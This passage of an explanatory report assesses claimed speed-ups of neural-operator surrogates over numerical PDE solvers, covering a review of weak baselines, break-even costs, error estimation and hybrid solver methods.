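They also warn against comparing a specialised network with a general-purpose solver, which gives up some speed to handle many problems. That warning applies less to Accelerated Understanding's model, which is also supposed to be general. A chip maker would still want to see the model tested against a solver written specifically for heat.

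### How often published comparisons are fair

McGreivy and Hakim, who worked at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, looked for papers that used machine learning to solve fluid-related equations and compared its speed or computing requirements with a numerical solver's. Their search ended in April 2023 and found 82 papers. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning beat the solver, four reported that it did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

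Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a numerical solver, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one and two used one of doubtful strength. By the review's ratings, 41 papers failed to compare methods at equal accuracy and 25 failed to compare against an efficient solver, with six papers failing on both counts. Only three of the 14 papers with strong baselines gave their main result as a speed-up, and all three reported speed-ups of between 2 and 5 times.

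McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the studies with stronger solvers, and the solver beat the network in seven. Two of the three exceptions came from Anandkumar's group. McGreivy and Hakim also assessed two of the largest claims from her earlier work but did not rerun the experiments.

| Earlier work | Claimed speed-up | McGreivy and Hakim's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, fluid flow | Up to 1,000 | 7 |
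| Physics-informed neural operator, fluid flow | About 1,000 | 7 |
| Fourier neural operator for irregular shapes | 100,000 | Unequal accuracy |
| Fourier neural operator, plasma | 1,000,000 | Unequal accuracy, and probably an inefficient solver |

In the original test of the Fourier neural operator, the network took 0.005 seconds and the solver took 2.2 seconds on a 256 × 256 grid. McGreivy and Hakim matched the network's accuracy with only 7 × 7 cells by using a solver that represents the flow inside each cell with a curved function rather than a single value. The network was still seven times faster than this solver, but it ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran on a laptop. That speedup is useful, and better than most networks in the review achieved, but far less than a thousandfold.

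The 100,000-fold figure for irregular shapes roughly matches the one on Anandkumar's 2024 slides. The million-fold figure comes from an earlier paper by the team behind the plasma study described above. The plasma solver took 160 processor-hours on a two-dimensional problem, which McGreivy and Hakim consider unusually long. They suspect it solved a large set of linked equations at every step, although simpler steps would have been faster.

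Published speed-ups may also be a biased sample. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative results, and none gave only negative results. The review also examined 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than solvers on such problems. Only five of these papers mentioned speed or computing requirements relative to solvers in their abstracts, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a solver.

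The review left out weather, carbon dioxide injection, solid mechanics and inverse problems, so it does not assess FourCastNet or the carbon dioxide study. McGreivy and Hakim emailed each reviewed paper's authors and received 15 replies about 23 papers, seven agreeing with their assessment, six disagreeing and two adding information. They changed seven entries as a result.

Anandkumar's 2026 essay does not cite the review. The newer tests of general physics models in the previous section mostly compare networks with each other, so they do not establish how much faster such models are than good solvers. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had themselves called for benchmarks that measure hardware performance as well as accuracy.

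### When a surrogate pays for itself

A surrogate has to save enough on each query to cover its training. It breaks even after

n* = (data cost + training cost) / (solver cost − surrogate cost)

queries, where the last two costs are for one query each. It is easiest to measure everything in solver runs. If the training data takes 2,000 runs and training costs as much as another 500, the surrogate has to recover 2,500 runs. If each query costs almost nothing, it pays for itself after about 2,500 queries.

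| Speed-up | Queries to break even |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 |
| 7 | about 2,920 |
| 100 | about 2,530 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,500 |

Once the model is about 100 times faster than a solver, further speed-ups hardly change the break-even point. A company could lower it more by running fewer training simulations.

The solver compute in this formula should be that of a solver only as accurate as the surrogate. Suppose a coarser solver matches the surrogate's accuracy with a hundredth of the original solver's compute, and the surrogate uses a ten-thousandth. Each query then saves only 0.0099 of the compute for an original run, and the surrogate breaks even after about 250,000 queries.

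FourCastNet 3 is a favourable case because its training data already existed. Training it took about 90,000 hours on graphics processors, and each forecast saves nearly all of the 96 hours on ordinary processors that an ECMWF ensemble member takes. If an hour on either type of processor cost the same, the savings would cover the cost of training after about 940 forecasts, or 19 ensembles of 50 members. If an hour on a graphics processor cost ten times as much, it would take about 190 ensembles, or just over six months for a weather agency that ran one a day.

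Accelerated Understanding can spread its training costs over many customers, so each customer will mainly compare the price of a query with the cost of running a solver. Very large queries to a model that reportedly has up to a trillion parameters may be expensive. If a query cost more than an equally accurate solver run, using the model would never save enough to cover the cost of training it. A customer might still pay more for a quick answer, for instance to control a running machine.

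### Errors in solvers and surrogates

A good solver comes with a way to estimate its own error. Its answer approaches the exact solution of the equation as the grid gets finer, and for many methods the error is roughly

error ≈ C · (Δx)^p

where C is a constant that depends on the problem, Δx is the spacing and p describes how quickly the method improves. If p is 2, halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter.

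Suppose a solver puts a chip's peak temperature at 84 degrees on one grid and 81 degrees on a grid with half the spacing. The change of 3 degrees must be three quarters of the first error, so the first answer was about 4 degrees too high and the second is about 1 degree too high. The exact solution should be near 80. The engineer can test this by halving the spacing again, which should give about 80.25. If it doesn't, the grids are still too coarse for the estimate. With the simple heat solver, the coarser of two runs takes only about 3% as much computation as the finer one.

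A neural operator can also run on a finer grid, but agreement between grids does not show that its answer is correct. Its answers converge to those of the operator it has learned, which may be wrong. For example, it could predict 83 degrees on every grid when the correct answer is 80. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested two neural operators on flow through porous material, retraining each at every resolution. Their errors stayed about the same as the grid became finer, whereas a solver's error would have fallen.

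An engineer can also still estimate a solver's error after changing the shape or the material. A surrogate can become much less accurate outside its training range, as the lithography network did on larger pieces of mask. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues acknowledge that data-driven models do not guarantee physically valid results and that estimating their uncertainty efficiently remains an open problem.

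Blurred detail can be hard to notice in an average score. In strong turbulence, eddies smaller than about a fiftieth of the largest ones carry only about 7% of the energy. A surrogate could leave them all out and still get the total energy nearly right. But friction inside the smallest eddies turns most of the flow's energy into heat, and small eddies help fuel and air mix in an engine.

A solver's error estimates measure how accurately it has solved the equation, but they do not show whether the equation or the material properties are right. Even on a very fine grid, a solver cannot predict every eddy in a chaotic flow for long. A surrogate trained partly on measurements, as the weather models are, can correct for some errors in the equations.

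### Combining a surrogate with a solver

An engineer can use both methods, with the solver as the final check. If a surrogate screens 1,000 designs and a solver checks the best five, the search takes five solver runs instead of 1,000. This reduces computation by at most a factor of 200, however fast the surrogate is. If the search also had to make up for the 2,500 solver runs in the example above, it would take more computation than using the solver alone.

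Using the surrogate's prediction as the solver's starting guess, as suggested earlier for chips, brings smaller gains. Suppose each iteration of the solver cuts the error tenfold. Getting from an error of 100% to 0.0001% takes six iterations. Starting from a surrogate's prediction with an error of 1% takes four, so the solver finishes 1.5 times as fast. If an error of 0.1% is acceptable, the solver needs one iteration instead of three and finishes three times as fast.

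NumPEx's *Neural Operator Acceleration* describes a closer combination. NumPEx, a French research programme on very large computers, uses neural operators inside Newton's method, which solvers apply to nonlinear equations. If R(u) is the residual of a guess u, each iteration solves

J · δ = −R(u)

and adds the correction δ to u. The matrix J describes how R responds to small changes in u, and working with it can take most of the computing time. NumPEx replaces some of this work with a learned approximation. A conventional solver checks and corrects the predictions, and the program switches between the two methods according to how well the iterations are converging.

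A solver can still reach the right answer when a network only approximates the slope. To solve u² = 10 from a starting guess of 3, Newton's method divides the remaining error, 10 − 3² = 1, by the slope, 6, and moves to 3.167. The exact answer is about 3.162. If a network gave the slope as 5 at every step, the next guesses would be 3.2, 3.152 and 3.165. These approach the right answer more slowly, but they still approach it because the program calculates the remaining error from the true equation each time. A very poor slope could make the guesses move away from the answer, and the program would then have to switch back to the conventional method.

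Users can also improve a neural operator's prediction without a solver. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues describe adjusting a trained network to reduce the PDE residual for a single query. This can make the prediction more accurate, but the small round of training added to each query reduces the speed-up.

In another type of hybrid, a solver runs on a coarse grid and a network adds corrections for the missing detail. Anandkumar argues in her essay that replacing the solver altogether is better. Two flows with different small eddies can look identical on a coarse grid but need different corrections, so the network has no single right answer to learn. Her team proved that such hybrids use training data less efficiently than neural operators. She also points out that running a solver and a network together often slows the calculation.

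The evidence on hybrids in McGreivy and Hakim's review is mixed. One hybrid that corrected a solver for three-dimensional flow was four to five times faster than an equally accurate solver, and they rated the comparison as fair. The developers of a better-known hybrid claimed speed-ups of 40 to 80 times for two-dimensional turbulence, but later found that a stronger conventional solver was faster than a similar hybrid. Anandkumar also objects that hybrids are typically hard to use for inverse problems because software cannot differentiate them. That no longer holds in general, since several hybrids in the review use differentiable solvers.

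### Speed-ups and their baselines

The speed-ups listed below are from earlier sections, and none comes from Accelerated Understanding's model. Most leave out training time and compare a surrogate with a more accurate solver. The clearest exceptions on accuracy are mask correction, where the neural operator made fewer edge errors than either optimiser, and FourCastNet 3, which scored better than ECMWF's ensemble. The simplified chip model uses no neural network and is included for comparison.

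| Task | Speed-up | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chip temperature, DeepOHeat | 1,000–300,000 | Celsius 3D, a commercial solver |
| Chip temperature, SAU-FNO | 842 | Finite-element solvers |
| Chip temperature, simplified model | 294 | The detailed model in COMSOL |
| Temperature during a chip layout search | About 3,700 | HotSpot, a network of thermal resistances |
| Chip simulation, Vinci | Up to 1,000 | Unnamed conventional tools |
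| Lithography simulation | 80–85 | Average of Calibre and Lithosim |
| Mask correction | 631 and 13,890 | A2-ILT and a level-set optimiser |
| Carbon dioxide storage | 400,000–700,000 | ECLIPSE on 20 Intel processors |
| Seismic inversion, Los Angeles | About 100 | Conventional full-waveform inversion |
| Drifting blobs of plasma | About 1,000,000 | JOREK |
| Plasma turbulence, GyroSwin | About 1,000 in computation | Full gyrokinetic simulation |
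| Weather, FourCastNet | About 45,000 in computer time | Conventional weather models |
| Weather, FourCastNet 3 | 60 in elapsed time | One ECMWF ensemble member on 96 AMD processors |
| Bacteria in a catheter | 120,000 | The simulator that produced the training data |
| Air pressure and drag on cars | 26,000 | A solver on graphics processors |
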